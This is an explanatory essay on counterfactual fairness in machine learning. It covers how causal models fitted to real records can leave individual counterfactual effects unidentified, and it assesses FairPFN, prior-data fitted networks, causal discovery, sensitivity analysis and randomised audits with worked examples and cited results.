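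Some properties of a benchmark's data are easy to overlook because they don't follow obviously from its settings. Panayiotou and colleagues found that causes and effects in the categorical models CausalProfiler generates had an average correlation of about −0.3. They had expected positive and negative relationships to be equally common and could not explain the result. They also found that only about 6 percent of the datasets contained every possible combination of values, even with 10,000 records, so many methods would have to extrapolate.

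The list covers only the data, but how researchers run the methods can matter as much. They should also report the number of seeds, each method's failure rate and how they tuned it. Ferdous and Gani, for example, tuned their methods on separate data but used the true causal graph to choose the best settings. They warn that their scores are therefore better than a user without the graph could expect.

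## Moving to real data, where the causal structure must be inferred

Real records contain one version of each person and none of the noise terms. To compute a predictor's average treatment effect (ATE) or counterfactual absolute error (AE), an analyst has to build a causal model from the records and use it in place of the simulator. The formulas stay the same, but the results are estimates that are valid only if the causal model is correct.

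### Fitting a causal model to records

The procedure has five steps.

1. Assume a graph that shows which variables directly affect which.
2. Fit an equation that predicts each variable from its direct causes.
3. Infer each person's noise terms. If the noise is additive, subtract the predicted value from the recorded one.
4. Switch the attribute and recompute everything it affects, keeping the inferred noise.
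5. Run the predictor on both versions of each person and compute the ATE and the AE.

Suppose the company in the hiring model has recorded each applicant's group and score, but not their skill. Scores average 1.5 in group 0 and 3.5 in group 1, so a regression gives X = 1.5 + 2A + noise. A group 0 applicant who scored 1 has a noise term of −0.5, so the regression predicts they would have scored 1.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 3 in group 1, which is correct. The skill predictor, 0.1 + 0.15(X − 2A), has an AE of 0, as it did in the simulator.

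Another model fits the same records equally well. Let U be a trait that raises test scores in group 0 and lowers them in group 1, so that X = U in group 0 and X = 5 − U in group 1. The scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 3 in group 0 and from 2 to 5 in group 1. But under this model, the applicant who scored 1 would have scored 4 in group 1, and the skill predictor has a mean AE of 0.30. Its ATE is 0 under both models.

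### Two models that no data can separate

More records would not help the company choose between these models, and a smaller case makes it easy to see why. Let A and V be independent fair coins. A is the protected attribute and V is a hidden trait that nobody records. The analyst sees A and a feature X, which could come from either of two models:

- **Fixed model:** X = V.
- **Reversing model:** X = V when A = 0, and X = 1 − V when A = 1.

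| Hidden trait V | X when A = 0, either model | X when A = 1, fixed model | X when A = 1, reversing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, each of the four combinations of A and X makes up a quarter of the records. This holds in the reversing model because 1 − V, like V, is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An experiment that sets A for everyone would not distinguish the models either, since X would equal 1 for half the people whichever value A was set to.

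A predictor that outputs 0.3 + 0.4X has an average prediction of 0.5 in both groups, so its ATE is 0 under either model. Under the fixed model, switching A changes nobody's prediction, so the AE is 0. Under the reversing model, switching A moves everyone's prediction between 0.3 and 0.7, so the AE is 0.4 for every person.

Mixtures of the two models also fit the records. If a share q of people follow the reversing rule and the rest follow the fixed rule, the records look the same for every q, but the mean AE is 0.4q, which could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

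The same ambiguity affects anyone trying to build a fair predictor. Let f(x, a) be the prediction for feature x and attribute a. Counterfactual fairness requires f(x, 0) = f(x, 1) under the fixed model and f(x, 0) = f(1 − x, 1) under the reversing model. Both conditions hold only if f gives everyone the same prediction, so no useful predictor can be guaranteed fair from these data alone.

In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, Duong, Li and Xu (2023) try to avoid specifying the full causal model. They train a neural network to summarise each person's features, then check the summary with two predictors, only one of which also receives the protected attribute. The summary passes if the attribute doesn't improve the predictions. If the outcome in the coin example equals X, the network could output X unchanged, and this summary would pass because the attribute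 would add nothing. It would pass under both causal models, although under the reversing model switching A changes X for everyone.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that when an attribute acts through at least one other variable, its effect on an individual cannot in general be computed from observational data, even with the full graph and no hidden common causes. They give two models of salaries at a startup that have the same graph and produce the same data. In each, sex affects salary directly and through job performance. In one model, these two effects cancel exactly for every employee. In the other, the noise in performance changes sign with sex, and switching a person's sex changes their salary by twice the size of that noise term. The average change is about 1.6, more than one standard deviation of salary.

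Loftus, Russell and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual fairness, acknowledge in their 2018 review, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, that equations can make the same predictions for every experiment and still imply different counterfactuals. They still defend making stronger assumptions than the ATE needs, because claims about fairness to an individual require them. Plečko and Bareinboim are less willing to make these assumptions, and compare getting the required knowledge to reading decision-makers' minds. Their doubts seem justified for an AE computed from real records, unless the analyst can defend the equations as well as the graph.

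### Assumptions that restore an answer

Additive noise is the most common such assumption. If X = f(A) + noise, switching A from 0 to 1 changes X by f(1) − f(0) for everyone. When A is exogenous, this equals the difference between the groups' average values of X. In the coin example that difference is 0, so switching A never changes X and the AE is 0. The reversing model violates the assumption because switching A raises X for half the people and lowers it for the rest.

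A weaker assumption, monotonicity, is enough here. Under monotonicity, switching A from 0 to 1 never lowers anyone's X. Since the average of X is the same in both groups, nobody's X can rise unless someone else's falls, so nobody's X changes.

*Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) discusses guarantees for "bijective" mechanisms, in which each noise value corresponds to exactly one value of the variable once its causes are fixed. Both coin models have this property, so it isn't sufficient by itself. The noise also has to act in the same direction in both groups. For a test score, this would mean people keep their rank when they switch groups. The paper also warns that heuristic methods can return estimates of quantities that the data do not identify, so a number from the software is no evidence that the assumptions hold.

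Counterfactuals are easier to infer in linear models. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) reports Pearl's result that experiments determine all of them once the analyst has identified the model's parameters.

All these assumptions concern the AE. The ATE needs a separate assumption that A shares no hidden causes with X. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) call the general condition ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded features, the value of the attribute must be independent of the outcome each person would have under either value. They note that nobody can test this in practice.

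Without that condition, the coin data leave even the ATE uncertain. The records show X under A = 1 only for the half of the population with A = 1. The average of X under A = 1 would be 0.75 if X would be 1 for everyone in the other half, and 0.25 if it would be 0 for all of them. The same limits apply under A = 0, so the effect on X could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. Multiplying by 0.4 gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the effect on the predictor.

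| Assumptions | Prediction ATE | Mean AE |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| A is exogenous | 0 | 0 to 0.4 |
| A is exogenous, and the noise is additive | 0 | 0 |

Exogeneity is doubtful in some standard datasets. Plečko and Bareinboim tested whether sex is independent of age and of race in the Adult census data, and rejected independence in both cases (p < 0.001). Sex does not cause a person's age or race, so the associations must come from something else, such as how people entered the data. The dataset has no variable that would explain them.

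Additive noise is easier to defend for some variables than for others. A student who reads well would probably read well in either group, so it is plausible that students would keep their rank on a reading test if their group changed. The assumption is harder to defend for occupation, because social expectations may push equally talented people towards different jobs depending on their sex. Occupation is also a category, so noise cannot be subtracted from it.

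### FairPFN on law school and census records

Robertson and colleagues followed this procedure to test FairPFN on two real datasets. The Law School data cover about 30,000 applicants to US law schools, and the outcome is based on first-year grades. Robertson and colleagues took the causal graph from *Counterfactual Fairness* and added two arrows, from undergraduate grades to the law school admission test (LSAT) and from the LSAT to first-year grades. Race and sex can then affect first-year grades both directly and through undergraduate grades and LSAT scores.

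They justify the new arrows by the order of events. That order rules out arrows in the opposite direction, since a test score cannot change earlier grades. But the order does not show that grades affect the score, because a hidden cause such as knowledge could produce both.

The Adult dataset covers nearly 50,000 people, with race as the protected attribute and an income of at least $50,000 as the outcome. Robertson and colleagues chose it partly because its causal graph is widely accepted, though they acknowledged criticism of its sampling and income threshold. Wide acceptance is weak evidence that the graph is correct, since published graphs of the same census data differ on whether education affects marital status or the reverse.

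Robertson and colleagues fitted the equations by giving the graph and the records to DoWhy, a software library for causal inference. For each variable, DoWhy tried several kinds of model, mostly based on decision trees, and kept the one that predicted best. They then used the fitted models to generate a switched version of each person and estimate the noise terms. Choosing equations by predictive accuracy is sensible, but it cannot detect a reversing model, which predicts the records exactly as well as its rival. They cite work on additive noise models for this step, so the AE values probably depend on the assumption that the noise is additive.

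The ATE of FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01 on both datasets, and its accuracy was close to that of an ordinary model. Its ATE varied less across the five test splits than the ATE of EGR, the method that constrains the gap between groups. If race is exogenous, the ATE equals the demographic parity gap, so it depends very little on DoWhy's equations.

The AE depends much more heavily on those equations. On Law School, the largest AE was about 0.05. The largest AE on Adult is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text puts it below 0.2, but the caption of an appendix figure gives a maximum of 0.75 and a mean of 0.01. The two maximums might come from different samples, or the lower one might leave out extreme cases. An AE of 0.75 would mean that FairPFN's prediction for at least one person depended almost entirely on race.

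Robertson and colleagues also repeated their comparison with counterfactual averaging on these data. The table gives the mean difference in predictions, followed by the standard deviation, for both these data and the simulations.

| Method | Simulated data | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 0.00 ± 0.15 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.06 |
| Unaware | 0.00 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |
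| CFP | −0.01 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.06 |
| FairPFN | 0.00 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |

CFP predicts partly from noise terms. In the simulations it was given their true values, and its mean difference was −0.01. On Law School, where DoWhy had to infer them, the difference was 0.09. The Unfair model's mean difference also rose to 0.09, even though it uses no noise terms, so errors in the inferred noise may not explain CFP's increase.

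Unequal group sizes explain both changes better. Let m₁ and m₀ be the ordinary model's average predictions for the two groups, and p the share of people in group 1. Counterfactual averaging gives equal weight to each person's two versions, so its predictions average (m₁ + m₀)/2. Unfair and CFP learn from the recorded outcomes, so their predictions average roughly pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀. The difference is

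(p − ½)(m₁ − m₀)

This is the same for both methods, which also match on Adult in the table. In the simulations, neither group is consistently larger or more favoured, so the differences cancel across datasets. Weighting the average by group share, as Zhou and colleagues do, would remove the difference.

The Unfair model's results on Law School fit this explanation. For each person, its difference from the average is half the AE, ignoring sign, so its typical (root mean square) AE is 2 × √(0.09² + 0.10²), or about 0.27. If switching race changed every prediction by that amount, the mean of 0.09 would imply that about 83 percent of the students belonged to the favoured group, which is believable for American law schools in the 1990s.

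The table therefore shows no clear sign that inferring the noise harmed CFP. But this is not very reassuring, because the same fitted model supplied both CFP's noise terms and the switched records used for averaging. An error in that model would affect both, so comparing them might not reveal it.

Another check, on the Law School data, has the same weakness. FairPFN's predictions correlated with the inferred noise in grades and LSAT scores about as strongly as CFP's did, although FairPFN never received those noise terms. Robertson and colleagues take this as evidence that FairPFN finds the fair information in the data. But the inferred noise roughly measures how a student did compared with similar students of the same race, so any method that ranks students within their racial group would show a similar correlation.

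### What pre-training can and cannot solve

FairPFN's users do not have to draw a graph or fit equations, because the assumptions come from the program that generated its training data.

Suppose a network is trained to estimate the mean AE, with 70 percent of its training cases drawn from the fixed coin model and 30 percent from the reversing model. Given records from either model, it should estimate 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The true value is 0 for the fixed coin model and 0.4 for the reversing model, so the estimate is wrong in both cases. More records would not change the estimate, because they are equally likely under both models.

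Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *FADO*. FADO is a network that estimates how much intervening on each feature would change the outcome on average. With unlimited data, the best possible network of this kind converges to the true effects if every causal model compatible with the data implies the same effects. Otherwise, it converges to an average of the effects implied by the compatible models, weighted by how common each model was in training.

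In their tests, FADO was less accurate where the data were less informative. On 200 new linear models without hidden common causes, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects. With hidden common causes, the correlation fell to 0.74. For features that had no effect, the average error rose from 0.02 to 0.17 standard deviations of the outcome.

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, reach a similar conclusion about Do-PFN, a related network whose training data include models with non-identifiable effects. They prove that such a network cannot in general recover the true average effect, even with unlimited data, assuming the errors from the non-identifiable models do not cancel out. They instead train a separate network for each set of identifying assumptions and leave the user to decide which set applies.

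In practice, the increase in error varied. On ten synthetic datasets in which the recorded features accounted for who got the treatment, Do-PFN's typical error was 0.586, compared with 0.515 for their own network, a small gap given the variation between datasets. In a setting with a hidden common cause, where the effect could still be identified through an intermediate variable, Do-PFN's error was 1.274, compared with 0.847 for their network.

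The theorem is less of a problem for FairPFN's ATE than for its AE. FairPFN's training data always have an exogenous attribute, which makes the average effect identifiable. If the attribute is also exogenous in the real data, more records should improve the estimate of the average effect, but this argument does not apply to individual effects.

Even identifiable effects can be hard to learn from an unsuitable training set. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) examines how much the recorded features confound treatment and outcome in the data used to train prior-data fitted networks. If most training datasets contain very little confounding, a network may underestimate confounding in real data, and the resulting bias may shrink very slowly or never disappear.

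Danisman and colleagues train networks on both outcomes of each simulated person to learn how the two are related. They point out that earlier networks, trained on one outcome per person, treat the two as independent. In the coin example, independence would mean that X changes for half the people, giving a mean AE of 0.2. Training on both outcomes replaces the assumption of independence with the relationship typical of the simulator. This is an improvement if the simulator resembles the real process, but real records can only narrow the range of possible relationships.

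A more cautious approach is to report the whole range of answers that the data allow. Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, train a network on causal models sampled so that no model with categorical variables is ruled out. They prove that its range of answers converges to the true range as the data grow. In tests with two yes-or-no variables, the intervals almost always contained the correct range, but they were wide. The queries were probabilities, and the average width was 0.67 with 100 records and 0.63 with 400. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses bounds to assess counterfactual fairness itself, taking scores that predict reoffending as an example.

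A regulator learns more from a range of 0 to 0.4 for the AE than from an estimate of 0.12, though the range is less satisfying. If even an AE of 0.4 is acceptable, the choice of equations does not matter. Otherwise, somebody has to defend an assumption that rules out the worst cases.

Pre-training on causal models does not by itself make predictions fair, either. Liu and colleagues tested TabPFN, which learns from simulated causal models but is designed to predict recorded outcomes, on four real datasets. It was usually among the most accurate methods, but they describe its improvements in fairness as "moderate and inconsistent". On the Heart dataset, its demographic parity gap was larger than logistic regression's for one protected attribute (0.30 versus 0.23) and smaller for the other (0.14 versus 0.20).

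They also removed 70 percent of the people in certain subgroups from the training data, to imitate biased data collection. On Law School, these were minority students with high LSAT scores. TabPFN's error rates then differed between groups by 0.33, compared with 0.23 for a random forest. On Heart, the difference was smaller for TabPFN, at 0.08 compared with 0.12. These are group measures, so the study does not show how TabPFN's ATE or AE would change. The mixed results are unsurprising, since nothing in TabPFN's training rewards it for removing the influence of a protected attribute.

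### Whether race or sex can be switched

All these calculations assume that the protected attribute can change while the rest of the person stays the same. Holland objected that nobody can make such a change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, object instead that the attribute is not separate from the rest of the person. A causal graph with a node for sex assumes that sex is a trait that exists apart from its social effects and would keep its meaning without them. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social status.

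This objection applies to fair labels. A designer who deletes the arrow from sex to choice of department assumes that sex would otherwise stay the same. If expectations about what women study are part of what being a woman means in that society, deleting the arrow also changes the category "woman".

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue that social categories often do not allow this kind of manipulation. A statement about what would have happened to someone if they had been of another race may then be neither true nor false. If so, a real person's AE has no correct value to estimate.

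Kusner and colleagues' reply to Holland, that a change of race stands for several narrower changes, also answers part of this objection. The analyst can name a specific change and ask about its effects without claiming that it captures everything about race. But the analyst must also specify when the change happens. For datasets that contain only selected people, such as admitted students, *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) considers changing a person's attribute either from birth or only from the moment of selection. It argues that when selection makes the attribute depend on people's hidden characteristics, counterfactuals from a model fitted to the selected people have no correct causal interpretation in either case.

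Suppose, for example, that the company in the hiring model keeps records only of the people it hired. Everyone hired from group 0 has skill 3 and scored 3. Those hired from group 1 have skill 1, 2 or 3 and scored 4 on average. A regression on these records gives an effect of one point for group membership, half the true effect. For a group 1 employee with skill 1, who scored 3, it gives a switched score of 2, but the true one is 1. That person would not have been hired in group 0, so the records contain no one in group 0 with the same skill.

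We can avoid most of these difficulties by considering only the group a person is perceived to belong to. Loftus and colleagues mention "perceived race" as one of the factors outside a person's control. The question is then how a decision would change if the decision-maker believed that the same applicant, with the same record, belonged to another group. That change in belief is easy to describe and sometimes to bring about, for instance by altering the name on an application.

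It also removes the need to infer any noise. The test score stays as recorded, so editing only the A column of the spreadsheet is now the right calculation, though it was a mistake under the broader reading. The two coin models then give the same AE for the predictor 0.3 + 0.4X, which is 0 because X does not change.

However, the narrower reading covers only the direct effect of the attribute, so under it the score predictor is fair and the skill predictor is unfair, as they were under the AE along the direct path. At Berkeley, it would detect an admissions officer who marked women down, but not the pressures that led women to apply to more crowded departments. Loftus and colleagues quote the original Berkeley study, which attributed those choices to women's "socialisation and education", and argue that this can still make the outcome unfair.

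## Testing whether a benchmark result carries over

Suppose a fairness method has a mean counterfactual absolute error (AE) of 0 on a synthetic benchmark. Before anyone uses it on real applicants, an evaluator can remove the advantages the simulator provided, one at a time, and see how much of the result still holds. The easiest checks, which only require rerunning the simulation, come first. Later checks require real records, and the last requires a real experiment.

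### Estimated counterfactuals in place of true ones

Many fairness methods take each person's counterfactual record as input. A simulator can supply the true record, but a user with real data has to estimate it. The evaluator should therefore give the method estimated counterfactuals and keep the true ones for scoring.

Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on simulated data, where a feature equals the attribute plus a hidden noise term and the outcome depends on both. They added errors to the counterfactual features and noise terms that the methods used. One method predicts from the noise terms alone, another averages a person's factual and counterfactual features before predicting, and theirs averages the predictions made from each. Their method did best at every error level when the errors averaged zero.

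When every error was exactly 0.001, the other two methods were fairer than averaging predictions, although less accurate. This is probably because a constant error affects both versions of a person equally in those methods and cancels out. Averaging predictions applies the error only to the estimated version, and the person's actual group determines which version that is. Still, an error of 0.001 is tiny for a feature whose standard deviation is more than 1.

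Larger systematic errors matter more, as the hiring model shows. If we average the score predictor's outputs for an applicant's two versions, the AE is 0 as long as the counterfactual scores are true. Two kinds of error change this:

- **Random errors** with a standard deviation of 0.4 points raise the mean AE to about 0.034. The prediction ATE stays at 0 because the errors cancel across applicants.
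- **A systematic error** of 0.4 points, from estimating the group's effect on the score as 1.6 instead of 2, raises the mean AE to 0.06. The ATE also becomes 0.06, because every applicant now does better in group 1.

An evaluator who adds only random noise is therefore testing the milder problem.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* applies the same test to prediction sets. Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a range of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. The paper's method is designed to give both versions of a person the same range. The paper measures failure by set disparity, which is 0 when the two ranges are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

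The next table shows the results after adding errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the noise terms. Without these errors, the three fair predictors scored 0 on both measures, and the paper's method had a set disparity of 0.

| Method | Mean AE, synthetic | Mean AE, law school | Set disparity, synthetic | Set disparity, law school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor | 1.219 | 0.723 | 0.713 | 0.405 |
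| Noise terms only | 0.267 | 0.087 | 0.135 | 0.055 |
| Averaged features | 0.191 | 0.045 | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| Averaged predictions | 0.189 | 0.056 | 0.115 | 0.037 |
| Paper's method | 1.219 | 0.723 | 0.118 | 0.029 |

The paper's method has the same AE as the ordinary predictor because it changes the ranges but not the predictor. Averaging predictions removed about 84 percent of the ordinary predictor's AE on the synthetic data and 92 percent on the law school data. The results were worse for predicting occupations from biographies. On that task, with noisy counterfactuals, the paper's method had a set disparity of 0.109, more than half the ordinary predictor's 0.199.

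Accuracy barely changed with these losses of fairness. On the synthetic data, the squared error from averaging predictions rose only from 0.826 to 0.847, while the AE rose from 0 to 0.189. The paper's ranges still contained the truth about 90 percent of the time. A user with real records can observe accuracy and coverage but not the AE, so they could easily miss the loss of fairness.

The law school results also depend on a linear causal model that the paper fits to the records and treats as the truth. They show what happens when estimates scatter around that model, but they don't cover cases where the model is wrong.

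Zhou and colleagues set a harder test, in which the output of a neural network trained on law school records served as the true population. The fairness methods couldn't see the true counterfactuals and had to use estimates. Zhou and colleagues' own predictor, trained on both the estimated counterfactuals and the factual data, was fairer and more accurate than the two rival methods. They found a similar pattern with census data, but there they used the same type of network to generate the population and to estimate its counterfactuals. That similarity probably makes the counterfactuals easier to estimate than they would be from real records.

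### A wrong causal model

An evaluator can also give a method a causal graph with a deliberate mistake. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, use a salary example to explain how such a mistake can make predictions unfair. Race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car a person buys. If the analyst reverses the last arrow, the car appears to be a cause of salary that race does not influence. A method that uses only variables that the graph shows as unaffected by race will then use the car, which brings the influence of race back into the prediction.

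Suppose race, coded 0 or 1, raises education and the measure of the car each by one unit. A linear predictor gives education a weight of 0.5, the car a weight of 0.4 and race itself a weight of −0.5. Under the wrong model, switching race changes the prediction by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the predictor appears perfectly fair. The true change is 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.4 for everyone. Training the predictor to reduce its AE under the wrong model would not help, because that AE is already 0.

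Ma and colleagues measured the damage on synthetic data with a protected attribute that has four values, held by 50, 40, 5 and 5 percent of people. They compared the distributions of predictions under different attribute values using the Wasserstein-1 distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which are both 0 when the distributions are identical. The next table shows their results for a method that predicts from inferred hidden variables and from features that the causal model treats as unaffected by the attribute.

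| Mistake in the graph | Attribute values compared | MMD, true graph | MMD, wrong graph | Wasserstein, true graph | Wasserstein, wrong graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed arrow | Average of all pairs | 8.42 | 10.11 | 3.07 | 3.79 |
| Missing arrow | 0 and 1 | 6.05 | 6.63 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Missing arrow | 0 and 2 | 7.97 | 9.33 | 2.55 | 3.62 |
| Missing arrow | 2 and 3 | 8.41 | 10.32 | 2.90 | 3.78 |

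The missing arrow does the most harm in comparisons involving the two smallest groups, because the attribute affects the feature more in those groups. An average over the whole population would give them little weight.

The distances are also far from 0 with the true graph. A predictor whose inputs do not depend on the attribute should give identical distributions, so something other than the missing arrow is also making these predictions unfair. Errors in inferring the hidden variable are a likely cause. For values 2 and 3, the missing arrow adds about 23 percent to the MMD and 30 percent to the Wasserstein distance, but most of the unfairness is present even with the true graph.

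Reversing the arrow slightly reduced the typical prediction error, from 1.34 to 1.30, because the method could now use a consequence of the outcome as a feature. Anyone who chose between the two graphs by predictive accuracy would therefore choose the wrong one.

Ma and colleagues' own method does not require a graph. It generates counterfactuals with a neural network, and its better version had an average MMD of 7.49 and a Wasserstein distance of 2.58. Both are lower than the other method's distances, even when that method used the true graph. However, they acknowledge that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without a causal model, and their method relies on assumptions that broadly hold in their simulation, including that the attribute has no causes. They also compared distributions rather than individuals, so their test could miss effects that cancel out, like those of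 the shift predictor.

### Graphs inferred from data

In practice, analysts rarely know which arrow is wrong. They may use a causal discovery algorithm, which infers a graph from dependences in the data. Several graphs often fit the data equally well, so the algorithm may find that two variables are linked without determining which way the arrow points.

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, show how to build a predictor from such a partial graph. They sort the variables by whether the attribute affects them in every graph that fits, in none, or in only some. Their strict predictor uses only the variables that the attribute never affects, while their relaxed predictor also uses the uncertain ones.

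Sometimes the partial graph shows that the attribute affects another variable even when the edges next to the attribute have no direction. Suppose the attribute A is linked to B and C, which are not linked to each other, and both B and C cause D. If B and C both caused A, this would leave a recognisable pattern in the data, and the algorithm would have drawn those arrows. A must therefore cause B, C or both, so it affects D in every graph that fits.

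Zuo and colleagues tested both predictors on 100 random linear models of each size. The table gives the mean AE for models with 10 variables.

| Predictor | Correct partial graph | Graph learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.288 | 0.264 |
| All features except the attribute | 0.200 | 0.203 |
| Relaxed | 0.023 | 0.084 |
| Strict | 0 | 0.079 |

The strict predictor is guaranteed to be fair when it uses the correct partial graph, but with a learned graph it keeps about 30 percent of the unfairness of the predictor that uses every variable. Zuo and colleagues see little difference in the relaxed predictor's performance between the two graphs, but its unfairness is almost four times as high with the learned one. The results vary a lot between models, but they are averaged over 100 models, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

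Background knowledge lowered the relaxed predictor's AE in another experiment with 10 variables. The AE was 0.075 when the researchers revealed the direction of 10 percent of the uncertain arrows, 0.018 at 60 percent and 0 at 100 percent. Zuo and colleagues also prove that knowing that the attribute has no causes is enough to classify every other variable. Their proof starts from a correct partial graph, and they assume no hidden common causes or selection bias.

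They applied this result to the records of 395 school students, with sex as the protected attribute. In the learned graph, sex affects study time, going out and two measures of alcohol consumption. The strict predictor doesn't use these four variables and has an AE of 0. But they generated the counterfactuals from a graph consistent with the one they used to choose the features, so the AE had to be 0. To test the choice of features, they would have needed counterfactuals from a different graph.

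In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) report that different discovery algorithms return different causal models, and that even slight differences can change whether an analyst finds discrimination. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) uses a language model to help infer a causal graph from a real dataset, then compares the fairness conclusions with those from other discovery methods. Nobody knows the true graph behind real data, so this comparison can show whether the methods disagree but not which graph is best.

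*Causal Humility* (2026) compares three discovery algorithms, PC, GES and FCI, on the Adult census data. A path from race to income can be visible in one graph, absent from another and unresolved in a third. According to the paper, failing to find a path under one specification is much weaker evidence than showing that race has no effect.

Small samples make such comparisons harder to interpret. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of gender on death among 299 patients with heart failure, first with a graph based on one expert's advice and the medical literature, then with a graph from FCI. The estimated direct effect changed from −6.88 to 3.17 percentage points, and the indirect effect from −4.48 to 5.03.

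These reversals are very uncertain, because the estimates under the expert's graph had standard deviations above 39 percentage points and so provide almost no evidence about the sign of either effect. The standard deviations under the FCI graph were below 10 points, but that does not make the FCI graph more accurate, since it recovered only 7 of the 27 links in the expert's graph. The expert's graph is also an uncertain standard, and it contains circular causation, which these algorithms do not normally allow.

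On a synthetic benchmark, an evaluator can run several discovery algorithms and compare each resulting AE and ATE with the true values. Counting wrong arrows is not enough, because some wrong arrows change the AE and others don't. In the hiring model, leaving out the arrow from group to score makes the score predictor's AE appear to be 0 instead of 0.30, while adding a false arrow from the shift to the hiring decision does not change the AE.

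### Hidden common causes

A graph can have every arrow between recorded variables right and still omit an unrecorded common cause. Sensitivity analysis measures how much such a cause could matter. The analyst states a limit on the cause's strength and computes every effect consistent with the data and that limit.

In the earlier region example, region influences both a person's group and their prediction, which is 0.7 in region 1 and 0.3 in region 0. The true ATE is 0, but the groups' average predictions differ by 0.24. Suppose an auditor sees each person's group and prediction but not their region.

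Let Λ be the largest factor by which a hidden cause can multiply or divide a person's odds of belonging to group 1. The overall odds are 1 to 1 and the odds in region 1 are 4 to 1, so the true value of Λ is 4. The auditor does not know this and tries Λ = 2.

1. In group 1, 80 percent of people have the high prediction and 20 percent the low one.
2. With Λ = 2, any type of person can be at most twice as common, and at least half as common, in group 0 as in group 1. If group 0 moved to group 1, between 10 and 40 percent of them would therefore have the low prediction, and between 60 and 90 percent the high one.
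3. Averaging the two groups, between 70 and 85 percent of everyone would have the high prediction if they were all in group 1.
4. By the same reasoning, between 15 and 30 percent would have it if they were all in group 0.
5. The difference is between 40 and 70 percentage points. The high and low predictions differ by 0.4, so the ATE is between 0.16 and 0.28.

| Assumed limit Λ | Range for the prediction ATE | Contains the true value, 0? |
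|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 0.24 | No |
| 2 | 0.16 to 0.28 | No |
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.29 | No |
| 4 | 0 to 0.30 | Yes |

The range is reliable only if the stated limit is. With real data, nobody knows the true Λ, but an analyst can check how strongly recorded variables such as age change the odds of group membership and judge whether a hidden variable could plausibly change them more. Reporting the smallest Λ at which the conclusion changes also helps. Here, an auditor could say that the predictor has a positive average effect unless a hidden cause changes those odds by a factor of 4 or more.

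*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2024) applies sensitivity analysis, which assumes a limit on the strength of hidden causes, to direct, indirect and spurious effects. It also trains predictors to limit the worst unfairness within the resulting ranges. Bellot and Dhir's pre-trained network assumes no limit on the strength of hidden causes, which is one reason its ranges are so wide.

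Simulation can test whether a method computes these ranges correctly. The evaluator generates data with a hidden cause of known strength, removes that cause from the records, and checks how often the range contains the true effect. The evaluator should also report the average width, since a range from −1 to 1 always contains the ATE on a probability. Repeating the test with Λ set too low, as in the first three rows of the table, shows how badly the method fails when the user underestimates the hidden cause's strength.

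*PC-Fairness* (2019) similarly tests ranges for counterfactual effects that the data do not identify. It computes the true effects by carrying out the interventions in a complete simulated model with four yes-or-no variables. Its ranges were much narrower than those from earlier methods, and some were narrow enough to change the verdict on whether discrimination exceeded the paper's threshold of 0.1.

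Even if Λ is 1, the AE can remain uncertain when the ATE is known exactly, as in the coin example.

### Randomised audits

An experiment can avoid the problem of hidden common causes. In a typical audit, researchers write fictitious job applications, randomly assign each one a name associated with a particular group, and send the applications to employers. Because the names are assigned at random, they are unrelated to the quality of the applications, so the difference in interview invitation rates estimates the average effect of the name.

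Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 applications with each type of name, and employers invite 10 percent of one set and 7 percent of the other. The estimated effect is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90/1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93/1,000) ≈ 0.012

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. The auditor needs no causal graph or equations to obtain it.

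The audit does not show which applications the name affected. The name may have helped 3 percent of them and harmed none. Or employers may have invited a completely different set of applications under each type of name, so that the name changed the result for 10 + 7 = 17 percent. Both possibilities would produce the same invitation rates. Zhou and colleagues mention randomised trials as a possible source of counterfactual data, but researchers normally observe each participant in a trial under only one condition.

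Software is easier to audit than people because the auditor can submit the same application under both names and observe both results. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the difference is the exact effect of the name on that application. This is only the direct effect, because the test score and schooling stay the same, so the score predictor would pass the audit despite its AE of 0.30.

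Names may also suggest traits such as social class or age, so the measured effect may not come entirely from perceived race or sex. Employers' responses to fictitious applications may also differ from their responses to real applicants.

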